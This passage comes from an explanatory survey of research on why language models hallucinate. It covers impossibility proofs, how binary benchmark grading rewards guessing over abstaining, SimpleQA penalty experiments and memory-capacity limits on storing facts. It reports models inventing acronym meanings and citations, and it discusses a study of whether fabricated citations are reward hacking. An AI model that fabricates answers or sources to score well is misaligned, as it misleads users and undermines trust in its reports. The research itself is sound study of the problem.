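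With 1,000 examples, the scatter has to contain far more than two million points. A learner with enough additional data would see repeats on one side and could work out which world it was in. Wu and colleagues therefore show that for every sample size there is a world where the learner fails, but they don't show that there is a single world where it fails at every sample size. The misleading samples are also extreme, because every example in them appears exactly once, which makes the monofact rate 100%.

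The result also depends on restricting the learner to two models. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner free to build any model can do more than repeat its training examples and still rarely hallucinate if it knows that the true statements have a limited structure. The VC-dimension measures this structure as the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible.

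For example, suppose a learner can rely on the true numbers forming an unbroken interval. The VC-dimension is 2, because with three numbers the outer two can't be true while the middle one is false. A learner that has seen 3 and 8 can safely state 5. Birthdays have no such structure. If you pick one possible date for each of 1,000 people, any combination of those 1,000 claims could be true, so the VC-dimension is at least 1,000, and it rises with every person you add. Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed rises with the VC-dimension, so this approach offers little help with arbitrary facts.

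### Four properties that conflict

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a conflict inside the model. He treats its components, such as attention heads, as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge of its own, that compete to shape the response. He proves that no model can have all of these properties when its components differ in what they know about the question:

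- **Truthfulness:** each component does best by reporting its own knowledge accurately.
- **Information conservation:** the components' contributions of information add up to zero, with information received counted as negative.
- **Knowledge revelation:** a component with relevant knowledge never loses by contributing it.
- **Optimality:** of all the responses that the model can derive from its relevant knowledge, it gives the one closest to the correct answer.

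A component that has learned the wrong birthday counts as "truthful" here if it reports that birthday, so the term doesn't mean factually correct. Only optimality takes factual correctness into account, by measuring how far a response is from an answer labelled as true.

One of Karpowicz's proofs relies on a result from auction theory. Bidders have no reason to misreport what they know if each is charged for the difference its bid makes to everyone else. These charges are never negative, and at least one is positive when the components acting as bidders contribute relevant knowledge. The total is then above zero, but conservation requires it to be exactly zero. The proof assumes that the components' knowledge is independent, which Karpowicz accepts is usually unrealistic for neural networks.

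Another proof drops that assumption. Each component gives a probability for every possible answer, the model averages these probabilities, and a scoring rule such as the logarithm measures the information. Suppose one component gives the right answer a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. The base-2 logarithm of the average, 50%, is −1, but the average of the two logarithms is about −1.74. The difference of 0.74 bits violates conservation. Karpowicz interprets such gaps as confidence that the evidence doesn't support, and finds a similar gap in the arithmetic of transformers.

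But a gap can appear without any false statement. A model that gives its best answer a probability of 50% could abstain. If the two components give the right answer probabilities of 99% and 90%, the model will almost certainly answer correctly, but there is still a gap of about 0.002 bits. Another theorem in the paper shows that, under idealised conditions, conservation prevents the components from contributing any relevant knowledge, so a model that correctly recalls a fact would violate it.

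Karpowicz concludes that hallucination is inevitable and that developers should manage it according to the application. But his theorem shows only that a model must give up at least one of the four properties, and in both of these proofs the property that fails is conservation. In his opening example, a model doesn't know how trade talks between two countries ended. It could respond that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that this response is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that users may find it unsatisfying.

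## Abstention and the way models are graded (2025 to 2026)

A model can avoid most of the errors that the proofs describe by saying "I don't know", but models often guess instead. In November 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each invented a different meaning for the acronym PGGB, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". To explain such guesses, Kalai and colleagues, who ran this test, prove that training on text pushes a base model towards falsehoods, even if the text contains none. They argue that post-training could remove these falsehoods, but that developers select models by their scores on tests that reward guessing.

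Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the earlier bound for calibrated models, wrote the paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. All but Vempala worked at OpenAI. They posted a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

### Generating text is at least as hard as judging it

The proof turns a language model into a classifier that labels each response as valid or erroneous. Half of the test responses come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of error. The other half are plausible errors, each equally likely to be picked.

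Any language model can take this test, because it gives every response a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, responses with a probability above 1/|E| get the label "valid" and all others get the label "error". The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model generated nothing but errors, all equally often. The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

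where

- the error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, which for hallucination means a plausible response with at least one falsehood in it;
- the misclassification rate is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly;
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses;
- δ is a calibration term, the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

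The classifier can err by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid response. It accepts an error only if the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the |E| errors together make up half of it. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

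The other case is valid responses that the classifier rejects. If they make up 20% of the training text, they add 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate, because training text is half of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Very little of this output can be valid. There are only |V| valid responses, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output. The rest of the 20% must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

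The inequality holds for every language model, but it only forces errors when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect a small δ after pretraining. If the model assigned probabilities above the threshold to 90% of its own output but only 80% of the training text, it could improve its predictions by scaling down all the high probabilities and scaling up the low ones. They show that δ equals the slope of the training loss under this rescaling. So δ is near zero once training has settled at a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A small δ is a weaker form of calibration than the 2024 bound used, because it concerns a single threshold rather than every level of probability.

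### The birthday case

With prompts, the theorem keeps the same form. |V| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any one prompt, and |E| the smallest number of errors. A question about someone's birthday, with the date format fixed, has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 errors. If the misclassification rate is 10%, then

error rate ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2 ÷ 364 − δ ≈ 0.194 − δ

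or about 19% before the calibration term.

A model could have a misclassification rate of 10% if it knows the birthdays in 80% of the questions and spreads its answers evenly over all 365 dates in the other 20%. Each of those dates has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore gets 20% of the valid half of the test wrong, which is 10% of the whole test. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, so the theorem's lower bound is close to the actual rate in this case.

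The 2024 bound was useless for birthdays at 99% confidence because it subtracted 0.82 for the ratio of facts to falsehoods. The new bound for arbitrary facts cuts that term to about 0.005 but subtracts more for sampling error. It still sets the floor near the monofact rate. When that rate is 20%, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a calibrated model trained on a million examples, and at least 18.9% for one trained on a billion.

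### What abstention does to the bound

Suppose the same model answers "I don't know" about everyone whose birthday it lacks. All of its output now lies above the threshold, but only 80% of the training text does, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound on errors drops below zero. The model makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Abstention counts as a valid response, but too much of it still makes the model miscalibrated, as in the 2024 bound.

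Kalai and colleagues say that adding abstentions to the training text would not resolve most hallucinations. In the example, if one in five replies in the text is "I don't know", whoever the question is about, a calibrated model also abstains one time in five, both for people it knows and for people it doesn't. It still invents a date in the remaining replies about the unknown 20%, so its error rate falls only from 20% to 16%. Abstentions in ordinary text reflect what the writer didn't know, which is little guide to what the model doesn't know.

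The version with prompts also assumes that the training data consists of valid dialogues whose prompts resemble those the model will later receive. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors where it does not hold.

### Errors that a better model avoids

The theorem does not depend on why the classifier fails, so it also covers mistakes about things that do follow a pattern. One of the paper's examples is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word based only on the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" in both cases. It must therefore give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, and likewise "his mind", so if the prompts are equally common, it errs at least half the time. This floor applies whether or not the model is calibrated,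 but the example does not allow abstention, because each prompt has exactly one valid completion.

A model that can use more of the preceding text does not have this problem. In a more recent example from the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. So some of the errors that the theorem predicts are limits of a particular model, and only errors about arbitrary facts remain no matter how good the model is.

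Even these errors persist only if the model is calibrated. The preprint makes this point in a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The theorem implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ, and post-training can produce such a model. Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a December 2025 talk, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

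### Tests that pay nothing for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this binary grading. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has some chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. On 3,650 questions about birthdays it has never seen, a model that guesses will on average give 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, scoring ten points more than a model that always abstains.

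"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The other, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give a 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may score lower than a reply containing hallucinations. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct.

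Kalai and colleagues think adding more hallucination tests won't help much, because a model that stops guessing loses points on almost all other tests. They contrast this with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly", which a single test can end because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. They therefore want the main benchmarks to change, a position the technology site InfoQ (2025) described as more radical than penalising errors in a few separate tests.

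The paper shows that binary grading is widespread and favours guessing. It reports no experiment in which the same model is trained under two grading schemes and the results compared, so its account of how strongly benchmark scores shape the behaviour of finished models is an assumption.

### Stating the penalty

The proposed remedy is to take off points for errors. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty for a wrong one, with one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

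p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With no penalty, it always pays to guess. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above a 50% chance of being right, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.) Giving L/(1 + L) of a point for abstaining and no penalty for errors leads to the same choices, because it only shifts and rescales the scores.

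Negative marking is an old idea, used in India's JEE entrance exams and in earlier versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in each question, an approach they call an open rubric. The harm an error does depends on the situation. An invented acronym, for example, matters less than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, developers can't agree on how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for one penalty loses under another. Stating the penalty means one model can come first at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

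However, no finite penalty requires an error rate of zero. If a well-calibrated model is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, it should give all of them at a penalty of 9, and about five will be false. A model that follows the rule perfectly has a limit on how unreliable its answers can be, but to avoid errors altogether, it must answer only when it is certain.

### Two models on SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while not attempting those it isn't confident about. Although the benchmark is meant to reward this restraint, developers often report accuracy as the headline result.

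In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% to 22%) but made far more errors (75% to 26%). If a correct answer earns one point, subtracting more than about 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of one point per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51, although a program that always abstains would beat both with zero.

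The 2026 rerun for *Nature* shows that the older model, o4-mini, had looked more knowledgeable than GPT-5-mini because it was guessing without being told to. With no instruction about scoring, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should guess, o4-mini's accuracy hardly changed, at 20.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose to 21.8%. GPT-5-mini's error rate also rose, from 20.8% to 76.7%.

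### A consistency check on four models

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether grading would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method has the model answer each question twice, independently, and then judge whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains.

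The table compares each model without and with this check. The score is in points per 100 questions, with a stated penalty of 1. The error rates are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary grading | Error rate, ordinary grading | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 18 → 30 |
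| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 14 → 17 |

The check cut errors in every model, and by about two thirds in three of them. But it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty, the check raised all four scores.

The verdict changes mainly because of the penalty itself, not because the models are told about it. When Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the check still raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 5 to 28. Stating the penalty did improve the models' behaviour without the check, most of all for Grok 4, whose score rose from 2 to 22. The check also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but there the models had been told never to abstain, so they picked the better of their two answers instead.

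At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check had negative scores and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too often.

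The check did not make the models reliable either, since it does not catch a false answer that a model gives twice. Under ordinary grading, about 13% of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro still gave were wrong, as were about 37% of those that Claude Opus 4.5 still gave.

### OpenAI's conclusion

In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues call it a common misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, writing that "they are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain". They also argue that better accuracy will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions are unanswerable and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. The preprint adds that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because binary grading still rewards guessing when a search finds no answer.

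They also don't think a model has to be very capable to avoid hallucinating. A small model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how sure it is.

The conclusion is right as a statement about what is possible, but it doesn't show that a model can reach zero errors while answering a useful share of questions. The theorem doesn't rule that out after post-training, though none of the models in these experiments came close.

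### Can a model tell when to abstain?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that OpenAI is wrong about the cause of hallucination. They say a transformer has to produce a next token and has no internal mechanism for abstaining. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true. Where training text is sparse, the model fills in something that sounds coherent. Better grading might reduce guessing, but the model would have no basis for deciding which guesses to drop.

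The point about having to produce tokens is weak, since "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. The claim about uncertainty is more serious, but the SimpleQA results count against its strong form. When GPT-5-mini went from abstaining freely to guessing, it answered a further 61.7% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the added guesses were right, compared with 43% of its original answers. The consistency check also removed far more wrong answers than right ones without consulting an outside source of truth, so both signals carry usable information about what a model knows.

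But that information is incomplete, and better incentives can only help a model act on the uncertainty it can detect. The negative scores at high penalties suggest this gap, as do the calibration errors above 70% that Kalai and colleagues report for most models tested on Humanity's Last Exam.

Ackermann and Emanuilov propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. It can approve only claims that its database covers, so someone must first collect the facts. It resembles the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues use to show that hallucination is avoidable. The two groups agree that a complete system can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, but disagree about whether the language model can do so by itself.

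### Would users accept it?

Many people may find a model that declines 52% of SimpleQA's questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did, less useful than one that always answers, even though the questions are hard. Karpowicz made a similar objection to truthful but incomplete answers, and under WildBench's instructions, an unhelpful reply rates worse than a flawed one. If users prefer confident answers, companies would have a commercial reason to supply them however benchmarks were reformed.

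Kalai and colleagues don't measure what users prefer, but they concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, which makes tests without a stated penalty more realistic. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution on request. It doesn't determine how cautious the model should be without a request, so someone at the company still has to choose. Besides answering in full or abstaining, a model can hedge or leave out a doubtful detail.

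### Are incentives the main cause?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* combines both explanations. It argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that grading raises the rate further by rewarding confident, detailed answers. If so, grading reform would lower the rate only to that baseline. But the paper's case for fundamental limits rests partly on the diagonal argument, which gives no error rate for ordinary questions, so the size of the baseline is unknown.

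Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate two possible causes of fake citations, training incentives and lack of knowledge. He registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at different stages of training. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for real but obscure ones, and a third for sources that don't exist. A model that invents citations only because it can't recall the real ones should behave much the same on obscure and non-existent sources, since it can produce neither. Naboulsi reasoned that its behavior on the two should differ if training has rewarded it for looking well sourced.

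Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, which shows that post-training can make a particular kind of falsehood much more common. This is consistent with the theorem about base models, which concerns falsehoods of every kind in text that resembles the training data. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models, more than asking for a longer answer did, but not in the original base models. Allowing the post-trained models to abstain made almost no difference because they hardly ever did.

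These results fit the incentive explanation, but the more specific prediction failed. The increase after post-training was not concentrated where the incentive to invent a source is strongest, and adding three more models did not change that. Naboulsi also trained a simple program to choose between answers by how their citations looked, without checking whether the sources existed. It chose the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A grader that didn't check sources would therefore reward fabrication, but this result doesn't show that it happened during post-training.

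Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that has only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations when asked for them. To settle the question, someone would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes.

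## Limited memory as a cause of false answers (2026)

Abstention can prevent errors only if a model recognises the claims it should reject. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Guo and Li prove that a model with too little memory cannot do this for arbitrary facts, even if its training data contained all of them. The resulting errors come from facts that the model has seen but can't store precisely enough to distinguish from falsehoods, whereas the errors in Kalai and Vempala's bound come from facts missing from the training data.

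### A list that accepts too much

In 1970, Burton Bloom described a compact way to record a list, now called a Bloom filter. It starts as a row of 0s. A fixed rule turns each item on the list into a few positions in the row, and the program writes 1s there. To check an item, the program looks at that item's positions and accepts it if they all contain 1s. The filter never rejects an item that is on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because the 1s written for other items cover all of its positions. This happens more often when the row is shorter.

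Guo and Li treat the known facts as the list, and the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the row. The items to check are all plausible claims. The comparison suits arbitrary facts because a model can only check them against what it has stored. For each claim, the model outputs a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is on the list.

The task is otherwise as easy as possible. The training data contains no errors, and every claim missing from it counts as a non-fact that the model should reject, so the model never has to guess about facts it hasn't seen. A few non-facts could be true claims that the data lacks, but facts are so rare among plausible claims that nearly all non-facts are false. Guo and Li count high confidence in a non-fact as a hallucination.

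### What each fact costs

Suppose that a share P(s) of the facts and a share Q(s) of the non-facts receive the score s. Guo and Li prove that, when facts are rare among plausible claims, the model needs at least this many bits of memory per fact:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) log₂(P(s) ÷ Q(s))

The sum runs over all scores. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if facts and non-facts receive each score equally often, and it grows as the scores separate them better.

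For a model that simply accepts or rejects each claim, let r be its recall, meaning the share of facts it accepts, and let f be the share of non-facts it accepts. The cost in bits per fact is then

r log₂(r ÷ f) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r) ÷ (1 − f))

At full recall, this reduces to log₂(1 ÷ f), a limit that computer scientists proved for Bloom-type filters in 1978. The formula gives these costs:

| Recall | Accepts 25% of non-facts | Accepts 1% | Accepts one in a million |
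|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 bits | 6.6 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 90% | 1.4 bits | 5.5 bits | 17.5 bits |
| 50% | 0.2 bits | 2.3 bits | 9.0 bits |

A counting argument explains the figure of 6.6 bits. It uses a long, numbered list of rules, each of which accepts a random 1% of all claims. One rule in 100 accepts a given fact, so only about one in 100ⁿ accepts all n facts. Finding one that does means searching through roughly 100ⁿ rules, and writing down its number takes n × log₂ 100 bits, or 6.6 bits per fact. That rule still accepts 1% of all other claims. Guo and Li use a similar search to show that a filter can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, although their method is too slow for practical use.

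If a rule needs to accept only half of n facts, roughly one rule in 5ⁿ qualifies, so the memory required falls to 2.3 bits per fact. This is less than half of the 6.6 bits needed to accept every fact, because the accepted half can be whichever facts are easiest to keep.

A model with 2 bits per fact must accept at least 25% of non-facts as true if it recalls every fact. If it forgets half the facts, the minimum falls to 1.6%, and if it forgets 90%, to about one in 27 million. So abstention still lowers the error rate, but the model has to abstain on facts it was trained on.

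Rejecting every non-fact takes far more memory. The memory required grows without limit as the number of plausible claims does, even if the program accepts only a small fraction of the facts. For a finite number of claims, the memory required is finite but can be large. In one of Guo and Li's experiments, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, which would take about 58 bits each to record exactly. With only 2 bits of memory per string, a program could record about one string in 30 and reject everything else. It would never accept a falsehood, but it would also reject about 97% of the facts.

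### Knowing which questions to answer

Accepting even 1% of non-facts can lead to false answers, because a question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers. If each had an independent 1% chance of acceptance, the model would accept an average of between three and four wrong dates for each person on the list. For someone not on the list, there would be a 97% chance that it accepted at least one date, and it would then have no basis for abstaining.

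A better design uses part of the memory to store birthdays and the rest for a filter that checks whether a name belongs to a known person. Each birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A filter that accepts every known name and wrongly accepts 1% of strangers' names takes another 6.6 bits per known person. With about 15 bits per known person, the model can answer correctly about all of them and give false birthdays for only 1% of strangers.

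Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, analyse these two costs separately. Their model must answer N questions, each with K equally likely answers. It sees the answers to M of the questions in training and has B bits in which to store them. Its error rate is at least

(M ÷ N) × δ(B ÷ M) + (1 − M ÷ N)(1 − 1 ÷ K)

where δ is the lowest possible share of wrong answers about facts from training, given B ÷ M bits for each. The second part of the formula is the error from guessing about unseen facts. With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes 3.3 bits per fact. A memory of 160 bits allows an error rate of 1.1% on 50 facts, but at least 65.3% if the model has to spread it over 500.

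More training data need not make a model worse, because the model could store some facts well and leave out the rest. But to abstain on the rest, it needs a record of which questions it can answer. The formula does not count the memory this record takes, which Wang and colleagues calculate separately. For 500 facts out of 5,000 questions, the record takes about 4.7 bits per fact, more than the answer itself.

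### Why confident errors make the best use of memory

The cautious way to use 2 bits per fact would be to recognise some of the facts and reject everything else. But models usually learn probabilities by minimising log-loss, which leads to a different solution. The loss is −ln x for a fact with a score of x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact with that score, so confident mistakes produce a large loss, and a score of zero for a true fact produces an infinite one.

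Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory has only one optimal way to score claims. It gives every fact the same high score, gives that same score to a fraction q of the non-facts, and gives all other non-facts zero. Doubtful claims don't get intermediate scores. This scoring takes log₂(1 ÷ q) bits per fact, so with 2 bits per fact, 25% of non-facts get the same score as facts.

Intermediate scores don't help, because if no fact receives a particular score, the model can change that score to zero, which reduces its loss and takes no more memory. Any non-fact that still scores above zero must therefore have the same score as some facts. Spreading the facts over several scores would take more memory for the same loss.

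Suppose the model has 2 bits of memory per fact and sees facts and non-facts equally often in training. Its lowest possible average loss is 0.31, which it reaches by giving a score of 80% to every fact and to a quarter of the non-facts. If it used its memory to recognise only half the facts, it would have to give every claim it rejected a score of about 34%, because the forgotten facts would be among them, and its average loss would be 0.51. With no memory, it would do best to give every claim a score of 50%, for a loss of 0.69.

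The score of 80% is well calibrated in training, where four fifths of the claims that receive it are facts. But it can be badly wrong in use. If people asked about 100 falsehoods for every fact, only about 4% of the claims with that score would be true.

This is a problem for the advice that models should abstain when uncertain, because the model's confidence is the same for these falsehoods as for facts. Any confidence threshold that rejects the falsehoods also rejects all the facts. Extra checks that rely only on the model's parameters cannot add information the parameters lack. They can make a model reject more falsehoods but also more facts, as the consistency check did in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, or they can help a model that uses its memory inefficiently.

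The preference for confident errors depends on log-loss. If the loss penalized false acceptances much more than forgotten facts, a model might do better to forget. Post-training with explicit penalties for errors, like those that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, could therefore push a model towards forgetting instead of hallucinating, but the model would still need more memory to avoid both.

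### Tests on random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with 8,767 to 33,085 parameters, to distinguish the 15,145 random strings from other strings of the same length. They then measured the models' scores on all the facts and on 200,000 random non-facts. Most non-facts scored close to zero, but some scored as high as the facts, as the theorem predicts. The models' scores contained about 12% more information than the minimum needed for the errors they made, which came to roughly 2 bits per parameter.

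Guo and Li also varied how heavily the training loss weighted facts relative to non-facts, from a quarter of the weight to eight times as much. Giving facts more weight raised their scores, but it also raised the scores of more non-facts, and the models stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore suggest that developers put more emphasis on rejecting non-facts.

Their second set of experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They left these parameters unchanged and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books. All twelve runs came within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum. In one ISBN run, the adapter stored about 3.44 bits per fact. Even with ideal use of that memory, a model that recalled every fact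 would give 9% of non-facts the same confidence.

The ISBN runs did no better than the runs with random numbers, so the pretrained model's knowledge of real ISBNs apparently didn't help. But Guo and Li gave the false ISBNs real prefixes and valid check digits, which left few patterns for the model to exploit. Some of the false ISBNs may belong to real books outside the chosen 10,000. In all these experiments the models judged claims that the researchers supplied, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would produce such falsehoods itself.

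### How much a real model can store

The limit's effect on large models depends on how many bits they have for each fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could then store 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

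*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) explains that the lower estimate comes from models that memorised synthetic biographies and the higher one from models that memorised random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

At 15 bits per birthday and 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than 900 million birthdays if it stored nothing else. At 0.8 bits per parameter, the lowest of the figures above, it could still hold about 370 million. If models could devote this much memory to arbitrary facts, few of their errors on short factual questions would come from a lack of space.

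Guo and Li reply that the memory available for such facts is far smaller than the number of parameters suggests. Their theorem counts only the information about the facts that a model retains after training. Common training methods, such as stopping early, discourage pure memorisation. Grammar and other regularities also take up memory, and a model learns them before arbitrary facts because learning them reduces its training loss more.

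As evidence, Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li with 400,000 synthetic profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in the training data. When it failed, it wrote fluent but false profiles. At 2 bits per parameter, this model could store more than 1,200 bits per profile, surely more than a few personal details require. Its errors on the rare profiles therefore seem to come more from too little training on them than from too little storage.

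*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues in which repetition also matters. They calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

The adapter experiments also show how much the training set-up can matter. Guo and Li's adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, which they attribute to the limited changes an adapter can make to a frozen model. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and treats that as a lower bound. The architecture doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a single transformer block can store F facts with a number of parameters proportional to F log F, the best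 possible rate up to a constant factor.

The theorem therefore relates memory to errors but does not set a fixed error rate for a model of a given size. If training sets the memory budget, developers can raise it. Guo and Li expect further training on arbitrary facts to help, because it leads a model to use more of its memory for such facts.

### Rules, denser facts and outside memory

The theorem assumes that the facts are random, but much real knowledge follows rules. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, then Carol is Alice's grandmother, and a model that knows the rule doesn't need to store the third fact. Wang and colleagues calculate how much such rules can help a model with 160 bits of memory that must answer 5,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. Its error rate is at least 87.5% if it learns 500 unrelated facts, but the minimum falls to 71.6% if it learns 250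 facts that each settle ten questions.

Rules also take up memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides what a model retains into rules, arbitrary facts and traces of which examples it happened to see. Only the memory used for arbitrary facts helps the model reject falsehoods about them. If a model with 7 bits per fact could use them all for the facts, it would have to accept at least 0.8% of non-facts to accept every true fact. If rules took up 5 of those bits, the minimum would rise to 25%.

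To test this, Xu, Guo and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes on invented family-style relations with 16, 256 or 6,400 rules. At the same model size, transformers trained on more rules accepted more false statements, while larger models accepted fewer. But the researchers set the acceptance threshold at the score of the lowest-scoring fact, so a single poorly learned fact could make a model accept many more false statements. They also did not measure how much memory the rules took up, and they call their evidence qualitative.

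The assumption that facts are rare among plausible claims is reasonable for names, references and long numbers, but weaker when there are few possible answers. For a yes-or-no question on a known list, a single bit is enough to avoid any error. When Guo and Li made facts 3% of all possible strings, their models still came within 12–17% of the theoretical minimum. At 30%, the gap grew to 40–45%, although the task became easier.

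The last assumption is that the model can't look things up. In ordinary software, a Bloom filter's false acceptances do little harm, because the program can check the full list whenever the filter accepts an item. A model without outside sources has no such list. Retrieval could supply one, and the model's memory would then no longer limit its accuracy on the facts in that list.

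## How far engineering can push the error rate down

For most purposes, a model that hallucinated on one question in a million would be as good as one that never did. If hallucination is a reliability problem, the proofs matter only where they prevent engineers from getting the rate low enough for the job. Kalai and colleagues lean towards this view, describing hallucination as an unintended result of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". They add that several techniques already reduce it substantially, even in leading models.

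Developers can also combine techniques, but how far this lowers the error rate depends on which errors each technique misses. Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions and one check catches 90% of those errors, leaving an error rate of 1%. If a second check catches 90% of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 0.1%. If it misses the same errors as the first, the rate stays at 1%.

### Looking the answer up

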